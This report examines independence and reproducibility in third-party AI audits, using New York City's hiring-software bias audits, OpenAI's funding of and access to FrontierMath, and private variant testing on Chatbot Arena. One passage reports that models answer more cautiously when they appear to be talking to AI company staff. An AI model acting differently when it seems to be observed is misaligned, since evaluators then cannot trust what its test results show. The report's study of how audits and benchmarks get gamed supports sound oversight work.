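# Independence and reproducibility in third-party audits of AI model behaviour

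## What independence and reproducibility mean in an audit of an AI model

An audit of an AI model is a systematic check of the model's behaviour, or of claims about that behaviour, against stated requirements. The auditor might ask whether a chatbot refuses to help with weapons, whether a hiring tool treats men and women alike, or whether a company's published safety figures are true. An audit usually includes several evaluations, which are tests that measure what a model does, such as the share of harmful requests it refuses. The auditor then compares these measurements with the requirements and reports whether the model meets them. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the standards vocabulary for inspectors and certifiers, adds that the requirements must exist before the audit starts. Otherwise the auditor could fit them to the findings.

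Governments and companies have begun to rely on such audits. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes an Illinois law of July 2026 that requires the largest developers (the companies that build models) to undergo yearly third-party audits from 2028. California has set up a procedure for recognising independent verifiers but does not require anyone to use one. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access to its non-public systems, data and staff. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people. Whether an audit deserves more trust than the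 company's own claims depends largely on who controlled it and whether anyone else can check it.

### First, second and third parties

In a first-party audit, a company checks its own system. In a second-party audit, a customer or business partner checks it, and in a third-party audit, an outside body with no stake in the result does. Self-certification is a first-party arrangement with legal or commercial weight, in which the company declares that its system meets a rule without an outside body checking first.

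Letting companies test their own models has good reasons behind it, since their staff know the system, can start before release and don't have to share secrets with outsiders. Kalkar and colleagues accept that a developer's internal testing is sometimes enough, depending on the risk of the use. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, also grant that insiders see more, but point out that the same company is racing to release the product, so its safety staff may come under pressure to narrow a test or approve a model early.

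The label "third-party" is less informative than it looks because sources define it differently. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, a consultant whom the company controls still does first-party work. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) reserves "third-party" for auditors whom the audited organisation did not hire, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, use the term more loosely and apply it to a 2018 review of Facebook's entry into Myanmar by a non-profit that Facebook had engaged. But they warn that if the company selects and pays the auditor, sets the scope and the access, and faces few consequences afterwards, the audit may be no different in practice from a first-party one.

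### The parts of independence

ISO/IEC defines independence as freedom from another's control or authority, and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) similarly separates independence of mind from independence in appearance. An auditor lacks independence in appearance if a reasonable and informed outsider would probably conclude that something had compromised the auditor's objectivity. Nobody can inspect an auditor's mind, so rules mostly deal with ties and incentives. A conflict of interest is a tie or incentive that could reasonably be expected to bias the auditor's judgement, whether or not it does, so pointing one out isn't an accusation of dishonesty.

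A company can gain control over an audit in several ways, and an auditor may be free in one respect and dependent in another:

- Appointment. A company that picks its auditor can pick a lenient one, or drop a strict one.
- Payment. This often goes with appointment but need not: a regulator could choose the auditor and send the company the bill.
- Access. The developer usually decides which version of the model the auditor sees, which records, and for how many days.
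- Tools and data. An auditor who borrows the developer's test questions or logs inherits their gaps. A developer that knows the questions can also train its model on them, which is why some testers keep a held-out set, items that the developer never sees.
- Publication. Many contracts give the developer a redaction right, the right to remove information from the auditor's report before publication.

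The Illinois law shows that an audit can have some of these parts without the others. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes the law as calling the yearly audit independent while having the developer retain the auditor. HireVue, a seller of AI hiring tools, did more than retain the auditor in its voluntary audit. According to Raji and colleagues, it commissioned the consulting firm ORCAA, controlled the scope, announced the results through its own public relations channels and made readers sign a nondisclosure agreement.

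In other fields, though, audited companies commonly pay their auditors. Raji and colleagues compared ten third-party audit schemes outside AI, from organic food to nursing homes, and in six of them the audited company selects and pays the auditor. All six require the auditor to hold some form of accreditation, and all ten give auditors access to confidential material. AI audits have adopted the payment arrangement without the accreditation and access that accompany it in these schemes. Kalkar and colleagues find neither criteria nor institutions for accrediting AI evaluators.

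### Threats to an auditor's judgement

IESBA's code sorts threats to independence into self-interest, self-review, advocacy (promoting the client's position), familiarity and intimidation. For AI audits, it helps to divide self-interest into existing financial interests and the prospect of future favours, because a remedy for one may not address the other.

An auditor that depends on fees from the companies it tests has reason to please them, a risk that *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) calls evaluator capture. Raji and colleagues cite studies in which car owners who could choose their inspector chose lenient ones, and were less likely to return to emissions stations that gave unfavourable reports. AI assessors are especially exposed to this risk because many are small, as Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes, and because they have few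 possible clients. Other professions start to worry when one client supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees. Brundage and colleagues suspect that auditors of the most advanced models may find it hard to stay below those levels.

An auditor paid a fixed fee whatever the result may still hope for future work from the client. Arthur Andersen earned both audit and consulting fees from the energy company Enron, and many observers think its fear of losing the client contributed to accounts that overstated profits by $1.5 billion. But Raji and colleagues also report a study in which the chance to sell other services made no difference to the quality of expert reports for takeover targets. Evaluators of AI models often hope for access rather than money. An evaluator that embarrasses a developer may not get the next model to test, and Brundage and colleagues think this can lead evaluators to soften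 their conclusions.

Self-review arises when auditors examine something they helped to make. Suppose a firm designs a developer's filter against dangerous requests and audits it a year later. Any flaw the firm finds is its own mistake. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore bar verifiers from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate.

Familiarity can weaken an auditor's independence even without payment. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, cited by Raji and colleagues, found that inspectors were more lenient with sites they had inspected before. For *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026), the journalist Jacek Krywko asked Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, about embedded evaluators. Chiodo described auditors who get a desk, go to the Friday drinks and then find it hard to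 criticise people who have become almost friends. The lawyer Lilian Edwards called the setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But auditors who stay with a company also learn how it works, and the evidence that rotating auditors improves their work is mixed.

Fear of retaliation threatens the independence even of auditors who take no money from the companies they study. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers who were studying how it delivers advertisements, and Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists loss of access and legal threats among the risks for researchers who probe AI models.

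An evaluator can also be biased against a company. Kalkar and colleagues ask for evaluators with no preferred finding, which would exclude a campaigner hostile to the company as well as a contractor who favours it.

### Repeating, reproducing and transferring a result

An audit is repeatable if the same team gets the same result again using the same tools on the same system. It is reproducible if a different team, working from what the first team disclosed, gets a consistent result on the same system. It is transferable if the same procedure gives comparable results on a different system.

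Other writers use these words differently, sometimes with the meanings reversed. In 2020, the Association for Computing Machinery swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" to match usage in other sciences (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*). "Reproduced" now means that a different team got the result using the original authors' materials, and "replicated" means that a different team got it using its own. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) reviewed 101 papers in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by “Reproducible”?* and found eight distinct concerns that researchers call reproducibility. The closest to transfer is what they call adaptability, the use of the original code on new data, which was the focus of only 4% of the papers.

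Even repeating a test is not straightforward with AI models. A model may answer the same question differently the second time, and the system itself can change. Brundage and colleagues report that companies update models during an evaluation, or switch to a weaker version without notice when their servers are overloaded. Results may also depend on who runs the test. In August 2026 the non-profit laboratory Transluce reported that models adapt to the person they appear to be talking to, and answer more cautiously when that person seems to work for an AI company. Krywko describes the effects as small on average, but because of them a developer and an outsider might run the same test honestly and get different results.

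What another team can do depends on what the auditor discloses about the tool:

- the code of the harness, the software that sends test prompts to a model, runs its tools, and records and scores its answers;
- the prompts, word for word, including any standing instructions to the model;
- the scoring rules and, where a judge model applies them (a language model that scores another model's answers), that model's version and instructions;
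- the settings, such as the version of the tested model, the date, the degree of randomness and the number of attempts;
- the transcripts, which record everything the model received and produced.

Transcripts let a reader check the scoring without access to the model. A team also needs the other items and the model to rerun the test. Brundage and colleagues find that many evaluators withhold prompts or settings. Sometimes they have a reason, since developers could train on published questions, and questions about biological weapons may themselves be dangerous.

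### How the two requirements come apart

In an invented case, a developer sells a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. A regulator appoints and pays a university team to test it, and the team reports dangerous advice in 18 of 200 conversations. The team is independent of the developer, but it does not publish its questions or its rule for what counts as dangerous, and it does not record the chatbot's version. When the developer objects that the team marked ordinary doses as dangerous, nobody can settle the dispute.

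The developer now publishes its own test of 200 questions, along with the code, settings, scoring rules and transcripts. The test found dangerous advice in two answers. A rival laboratory runs the whole package and gets the same figure, apart from some chance variation. Nobody can check the independent auditor's result, so the only reproducible audit of the two comes from the party with the most to gain from a good result.

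The developer's openness earns it some trust, because a conflict of interest does harm through choices that readers cannot see, such as a generous scoring rule or the omission of an awkward transcript. Here a pharmacist can read all 200 answers and dispute the scores. The rival can notice that every question concerns a single medicine, write 50 new ones about combinations, and find dangerous advice in nine of the answers. It can also try the test on a competitor's chatbot, though the test might not transfer. If the rule counts an answer as safe only when it contains the developer's stock sentence about asking a pharmacist, an equally careful chatbot will score badly. These checks happen only if someone has the skill, the money and continued access to the product, and makes the effort.

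A rerun covers only the questions in the package. If none of them concerns doses for children, repeating the audit will not show how the model answers such questions. A rerun also cannot show whether the developer ran another test and withheld the result because it was unfavourable. Pre-registration, which Brundage and colleagues recommend, helps reveal withheld results because the auditor records the questions and the criteria for success before seeing any results. It does not help with tests that nobody planned. For example, the facial recognition company Clearview AI advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups under a civil liberties group's method, but much of the legal trouble that Raji and colleagues describe concerned how the company had obtained its photographs, an issue that repeating an accuracy test would not reveal.

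For this reason, it matters who chooses the questions. Auditors can answer some questions only if the developer gives them access. Kalkar and colleagues want reports to list what the auditor could not examine and to allow "insufficient evidence" as a finding, so that a company gains nothing by withholding records.

### Questions for every case

The same questions apply to a city's law, a benchmark, a published tool, an assessment inside a company and a company's declaration about itself:

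1. Who appointed the auditor, and who could replace it?
2. Who paid, and did the auditor have other business with the company or hope for more?
3. Who decided what the auditor could see, and for how long?
4. Whose tests, software and data did the auditor use?
5. Who controlled publication, and what could the company remove?
6. What did the auditor disclose about its prompts, code, scoring rules, settings and transcripts?
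7. Could the same team repeat the result, and could a different team reproduce it?
8. Would the procedure transfer to another developer's system?
9. What did nobody test, and can a reader of the published report tell?

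## New York City's hiring-software law and its independent auditors

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require independent bias audits of commercial AI systems. The city council passed it in 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. It covers software that scores, ranks or sorts people who apply for a job or a promotion. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for racial and sex bias within the past year. They must also post a summary of the results on their website and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

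These duties fall on the employer, although most employers rent their tools from a vendor. The city has little power over vendors based elsewhere. The law also sets no pass mark. If an audit finds that a tool strongly favours men, Local Law 144 allows the employer to publish the result and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply.

### Who counts as independent

The city's test of independence is in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). An auditor must be capable of objective and impartial judgement, and three ties disqualify:

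- involvement, now or in the past, in using, developing or distributing the tool;
- an employment relationship with the employer or the vendor at any point during the audit;
- a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in the employer or the vendor at any point during the audit.

The first bar addresses self-review by excluding anyone who ever helped build the tool. The other two apply only during the audit, so an auditor could take a job with the vendor a week after delivering the report.

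The rule doesn't mention audit fees, earlier work for the same client, advice sold alongside the audit or the hope of future contracts. In practice the employer or the vendor picks and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one the next year.

All of these ties occurred in practice. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. Many had audited companies they already worked with, and several also sold advice. Two who helped companies prepare for audits said that this wider work paid better than the audit alone. Two interviewees pointed out that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US accounting law passed after the Enron scandal, forbids financial auditors from selling certain other services to their clients. Some employers had another department of their own company do the audit and called it independent.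 This appears to breach even the city's loose rule, because the auditors were the company's own employees.

Some auditors defended working closely with clients. One said clients needed help with record-keeping before they could be audited well. Others refused to advise clients, or refused to call themselves auditors if they did.

### The impact ratio

The audit centres on one calculation. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward, and its impact ratio is:

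impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. American regulators have long used a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, so this tool is exactly at the threshold. The auditor must calculate the ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but does not have to do so for age or disability.

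When a tool gives applicants scores instead of a yes or no, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median of all applicants. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it, the ratio is a perfect 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers and 15 of them are men, 15% of the men and 5% of the women get interviews, so the ratio at the interview cut-off is 0.33. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) criticise the median for this reason in *Auditing the Audits*. They collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports.

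### How the data change the result

The formula is simple, so most of the room for error or manipulation is in the data, which the employer or vendor supplies. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that vendors were often reluctant to share the data. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, the rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the tool and what evidence to collect.

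Missing information about applicants can greatly change the result. In the example above, suppose another 30 people applied without giving their sex. The audit must report their number but leaves them out of the calculation, so the published ratio stays at 0.8. If all 30 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 130, or 31%, and the ratio would be 0.62. If all 30 were women whom it advanced, the rate would be 70 out of 130, or 54%, slightly higher than the men's.

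Gerchick and colleagues ran this calculation on the published audits, 83% of which reported missing data on race or sex. In the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios could fall below 0.8. That case is unlikely, because it puts every unknown applicant in a single group. When they assumed that unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

An employer may also rely on data pooled from several companies, provided it has contributed its own records or has never used the tool. Suppose one employer's tool advances 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.5, and other employers contribute records in which the tool advanced 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women. The pooled totals are 500 of 1,000 men and 475 of 1,000 women, so the first employer can post a ratio of 0.95. Readers often can't tell how much of the pooled data came from the employer that posted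 the audit. Gerchick and colleagues noticed that audits of HireVue's tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to share some results. Pooling might explain this, but the reports didn't make that clear.

The rule lets auditors leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, though they must still give its size and selection rate. This is statistically sound, because a single outcome can change a small group's ratio substantially. In one of the city's worked examples, the only ratio below 0.8 is for Native American and Alaska Native women, of whom the tool advanced 7 out of 17. If the tool had advanced one more, their ratio would have risen from 0.79 to 0.90. But the exemption mostly affects the same groups. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of what employers published, found that audits omitted 20% of impact ratios on these grounds, most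 of them for Indigenous groups.

If an employer has too few records, the auditor may use test data. Some auditors made up applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores will be similar on average for men and women whatever the real tool does, so such an audit measures the generator rather than the tool. Employers can also leave out some periods of real data if they disclose the omission. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that a dishonest firm could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but said their own firm would not.

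Outsiders can seldom catch such choices, because the employer has to publish a summary with the number of applicants, the rates and the ratios, but not the underlying records. A second team can therefore do little more than redo the division. Gerchick and colleagues found some tables in which the selection rate didn't match the numbers beside it. In 54% of audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which the city's formula rules out, so auditors were not all comparing groups in the same way.

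Every auditor is supposed to use the same formula, so the procedure should transfer easily. But 62% of the audits didn't identify the job in question, and without version numbers it was hard to tell whether a tool had changed from one year to the next. Some employers and auditors erased the previous audit by posting the new one at the same web address.

### What employers published

For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers in October and November 2023. They searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, mainly companies that had hired Cornell graduates, and spent up to 30 minutes on each. After checking, the researchers counted 18 employers with an audit report (5%) and 13 with a notice to candidates (3%). Among the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had an audit report and 12 had a notice.

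The 95% of employers with no public audit were not necessarily breaking the law. An employer might not use such software, might use it but believe the law doesn't apply, or might have an audit and be hiding it. The researchers called this "null compliance", meaning that nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing audit is a violation. When they emailed the employers to check, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs.

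Of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports, only nine were below 0.8. But many of the auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed thought that a large share of hiring tools, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. *Null Compliance* also describes an employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups. Employers have a motive to withhold bad ratios, which may help someone sue them for discrimination. A lawsuit could cost more than the city's maximum fine of $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation.

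In a later and larger collection, Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. This is consistent with the earlier figure, which counts individual ratios rather than audits, because each audit contains many ratios. But it means many employers did publish unflattering numbers, which suggests that fear of lawsuits is only part of the explanation.

### Enforcement, and the city's reply

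The city relied largely on complaints to enforce the law, although applicants can't easily complain about software they don't know about. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller found that enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

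RiskTemplate's compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city looked at 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations that the city had missed. It also reports that the city had received only two complaints, and that only three of the 12 test calls the Comptroller's staff made reached the right place. According to a newsletter from the Comptroller, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble spotting violations by employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit.

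The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI has an interest in stricter enforcement, since it sells the bias audits the law requires and produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

The department has since become more aggressive in general. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes more money, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission. It is unclear how much of this effort has gone into hiring software. The city council also passed Local Law 25 of 2026, which orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. Neither development appears to have changed the definition of an independent auditor or the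 test for which tools need an audit.

### Independence or scope

Groves and colleagues blame the law's definitions of both the auditor and the tool, and the evidence is stronger for the definition of the tool. A tool falls under the law only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If two employers rent the same program, one that counts its score as 60% of the decision must get an audit, while one that counts the score and an interview equally does not have to. Outsiders can't see these weights, so each employer in effect decides for itself whether it needs an audit, much as many companies assess their own systems under the EU's AI Act.

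The city said it changed the definition during drafting for "greater focus". Vendors and hiring platforms had complained that the law was too broad and burdensome, and one platform wanted to let internal teams do the audits. Civil society groups asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" wording behind the test, and warned that employers would use it to declare themselves exempt. The 23 replies fit that warning but don't prove it, since some of those employers may have had no such software.

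A stricter definition of independence would not have affected employers that never hired an auditor. Even if the city assigned auditors itself, it would first need to know which employers to audit. *Null Compliance* therefore proposes that the law cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, regardless of how much weight the employer says it gives the result.

Independence may have mattered more among the audits that employers did publish. An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to accept a convenient pool of data, or not to press a vendor for missing records. But none of these studies compares auditors who had other business with their clients to auditors who had none, so we can't tell from them how often this happened. The rules allowed many of the worst flaws, such as the unknown applicants and the median cut-off, so an independent auditor could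 have produced the same report.

Groves (2024), in *Code & conduct*, a policy report on the same interviews, credits the law with giving auditors a standard test and prompting some companies to examine their use of AI more closely. One interviewee compared the law to the first pancake, which always comes out badly but makes the later ones better.

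## FrontierMath and Chatbot Arena, where tested companies had a hand in the test

New York's law let employers and vendors supply the data for their own audits. AI developers have had a similar influence over benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Two cases came to light in early 2025. OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and could see most of the answers. On Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by visitors' votes, a few large companies had privately tested many versions of their models before release. Newer models have since overtaken the scores from that time, but both arrangements continue in altered form.

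### What OpenAI paid for and could see

The research institute Epoch AI built FrontierMath with the help of more than 60 mathematicians. A program checks each answer, so nobody has to judge a proof. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 core problems. OpenAI could see all the problems and solutions except the solutions to a planned set of 50, which Epoch would withhold. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it could not share the problems or answers with others without OpenAI's written agreement. An outside team would therefore need permission from OpenAI, one of the companies being tested, to reproduce Epoch's scores.

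When Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024, it did not name OpenAI as the sponsor, because its contract required OpenAI's permission to do so. OpenAI gave permission shortly before 20 December, the day it announced its o3 model and a record FrontierMath score. Epoch then thanked OpenAI for its support in a new version of its paper, but did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems or could see the solutions. Epoch explained this only after a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained about the secrecy. By late January 2025, Fortune (2025) had called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal".

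The post's main complaint concerned the mathematicians. Epoch had made them sign nondisclosure agreements and told them to keep the problems out of email and online editors. Many assumed that no AI company would see their work. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that Epoch had told some of them an AI lab was paying, but not which one. Besiroglu called this a mistake and said the contract had barred Epoch from revealing the funder or its access to the data. But Epoch later said the contract did allow it to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work.

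Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had promised verbally not to train its models on the problems. One contributor doubted that even a written promise would help much, since it was unclear how anyone could check whether OpenAI had kept it. Other commenters pointed out that a company can exploit a test without training on it. For example, it could build 20 small experimental models, run them all on FrontierMath and base its final model on the design that scores best.

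### The two o3 scores

According to The Decoder, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25.2% of the FrontierMath problems, while the best earlier model had solved 2.0%. OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and Epoch ran its own test. Crouse (2025) reports in *OpenAI's o3* that the released model scored only about 10%.

There are several innocent explanations for the gap:

- The model had changed. ARC Prize, which runs a different benchmark, reports that OpenAI confirmed the released o3 was not the model it had previewed in December.
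- The released model had less computing power to spend on each problem. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had said in December that the high score came from "aggressive" computing settings, and BusinessGhana notes that OpenAI's published results also included a lower-bound score.
- OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness than Epoch did.
- The problems were different. OpenAI used an early set of 180 problems and Epoch a later set of 290.

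The change of problems can't explain the whole gap. If o3 had solved a quarter of the original 180 problems and none of those added later, it would still have scored 45 out of 290, or 16%. Differences in the model, the computing budget or the harness must also have contributed.

The two scores don't tell us much about whether OpenAI cheated by tuning the December model on problems whose answers it held. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the preview's training had included 75% of another benchmark, the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. But that dataset was public, and none of these accounts contains direct evidence that OpenAI did the same with FrontierMath. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, personally thought the December score was legitimate, but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test on held-out problems. Epoch was still preparing those problems, and OpenAI then released a different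 model.

### FrontierMath in late 2026

Epoch later published a comparison that tests the suspicion more directly. FrontierMath now has a main set, Tiers 1–3, and a smaller set of research-level problems, Tier 4. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI could see all 290 private problems in the main set and the solutions to 237 of them, as well as 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems with their solutions. If OpenAI had tuned its models on this material, they should do worse on the rest.

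A later OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Pro, solved 52% of the main-set problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. In Tier 4, it did worse on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, solving 25% of them and 55% of the others. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. These results are mildly reassuring, but the main set has only 53 problems with held-out solutions. With so few, chance alone could produce a gap of about 15 percentage points, so the comparison could easily miss a modest advantage from having the solutions.

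The benchmark also contained many errors, which few outsiders could notice because the problems were secret. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, came out in June and addressed errors in 42% of the problems. It has 338 problems, 12 of them public, and its web page has a notice about OpenAI's funding and access.

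OpenAI's models now score far above the 10% that Epoch measured for o3. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 50% of the main set and 38% of Tier 4 even before the corrections. Epoch has since introduced a harder test, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom), in which models must prove or disprove 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. A sponsor can't get early access to the answers, because nobody had them when the test was written. The models must also write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them.

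### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, since renamed LMArena and then Arena, began in 2023 as an academic project. A visitor asks a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site uses the votes to estimate a strength for each model, such that:

chance that model A beats model B = A's strength ÷ (A's strength + B's strength)

It then converts the strengths into ratings. A model with a 20-point lead over another should win about 53% of their contests. Since visitors keep writing new questions, a developer can't simply memorise a fixed list.

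Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed about two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer that competes on the site, and they disclosed this conflict of interest. They began investigating after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than its rivals.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that some developers entered several variants of an unreleased model in Chatbot Arena under false names, saw the results privately and then chose which one to release. It counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, but none from academic laboratories. Meta's tests came just before it released Llama 4.

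In early April one of those models, Llama 4 Maverick, jumped to second place. Users were puzzled because they found it no better than some lower-ranked models. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* recounts that Meta seemed to have entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one available to users. In a statement quoted by the blogger Simon Willison (2025), the site's operators said Meta should have made this clearer. They published more than 2,000 of the model's contests and added the public version to the site.

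### How choosing the best score inflates it

Private testing can raise a rating even if the variants are all equally good. Every rating contains some random error, because it depends on which visitors happened to vote and what they asked. A developer that picks the highest-rated variant will tend to pick one whose rating is too high by chance.

Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good variants, and the error in each rating is independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points. Any one variant has only a 2% chance of being overrated by 20 points or more. But the chance that this happens to at least one of the 27 is 46%. On average, the best score will be:

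expected best score = true rating + standard deviation × m

Here m is the average maximum of N random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For 27 draws, m is about 2.0, so the best score is about 20 points too high on average.

| Variants tested | m | Expected excess, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

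Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by entering two identical copies of a small Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. The margins of error were around 20 points each way, or a standard deviation of about 10 if they are the usual 95% intervals.

Arena replied that such a difference is ordinary statistical noise. That is true, but noise is enough to produce the selection effect, because Cohere could have kept the score of 1069 and discarded the 1052.

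Arena had a better case against the paper's simulations. One passage puts the gain at about 100 points from 10 variants, and another puts it at about 50 points from 20. As Arena pointed out, the gain depends on how widely the simulated scores vary, which the researchers chose themselves. Arena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. By the formula above, this implies a standard deviation of about 5 points rather than 10. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how noisy the ratings are, and the noise shrinks as more people vote.

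If the variants differ in quality, part of the gain from choosing among them is real. Arena argued that it is good to help developers find their best model. But the variant that wins on Arena is the one its voters like best, and the Maverick episode suggests that it may not be the best model for other uses.

### Arena's defence and its new rules

Arena denied favouring large companies. It said any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that Cohere itself tested nine unreleased models in 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. It also rejected the charge that its policy was unstated, pointing to rules on unreleased models it had published in March 2024. But in the same reply it promised to "explicitly state" that developers may test multiple variants, so the earlier rules had apparently not made this clear.

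In an earlier reply, Arena had stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. Willison was disappointed by this answer. The policy doesn't solve the selection problem, because the developer can release whichever variant scored best.

Under its new rules, LMArena addresses the problem by collecting more votes. Under the policy it published in May 2025, if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, LMArena labelled the released model's rating "provisional" until visitors had cast 2,000 new votes after the release. In September 2025 the site extended a similar label, "preliminary", to every model that a developer had tested anonymously before release, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

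Fresh votes help because the winning variant's earlier luck does not carry over to them. They help more if the site stops counting the old votes. If a variant is overrated by 20 points after 3,000 votes and the site collects 2,000 fresh ones, the expected excess falls to 12 points when all 5,000 votes count and to zero when only the fresh ones do.

### Which remedy answers which influence

A company can influence a test by paying for it, seeing its items, or choosing which version of a model is tested or which result is published. A remedy for one of these may not address the others.

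When a company pays a tester, the tester should disclose the payment, preferably before anyone agrees to contribute. Epoch has promised to do so. The tester also needs to be free to publish results the company won't like. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* discloses that xAI paid Epoch to test its Grok 4 model, but Epoch signed no nondisclosure agreement and published a Tier 4 score of 2%. Disclosure doesn't remove the financial incentive, but it lets readers take that incentive into account.

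When a developer can see a test, the remedy is to hold out some items, but this works only to the extent that those items are hidden from the developer. In FrontierMath's main set, OpenAI could read the held-out problems and try to solve them itself. Testing a model on its developer's own servers also sends the questions to the developer. Epoch ran a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on another firm's servers for data security, but it can't do this with a model that only the developer hosts.

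A constant supply of new questions does not fully replace a held-out set. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the questions Chatbot Arena visitors asked in December 2024 were asked again word for word in January. They estimate that OpenAI and Google together received about 40% of the site's data. To test how much such data might help, they trained three versions of a small model. On a set of 500 Arena questions, the version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of its comparisons with a Meta model, while the version trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9%. The Arena data did not improve the small model's score on a general knowledge test. Arena objected that a judge model, rather than human voters, had scored the answers. The experiment suggests that the data give developers an advantage, but not how large it is on the live site.

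A tester can stop a developer from entering a special version by testing the public release and recording exactly which version it used. If testing has to start earlier, the tester can check afterwards that the tested model matches the released one. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 2026, requires a developer that wants a score published at an early release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model from the ranking if the two differ.

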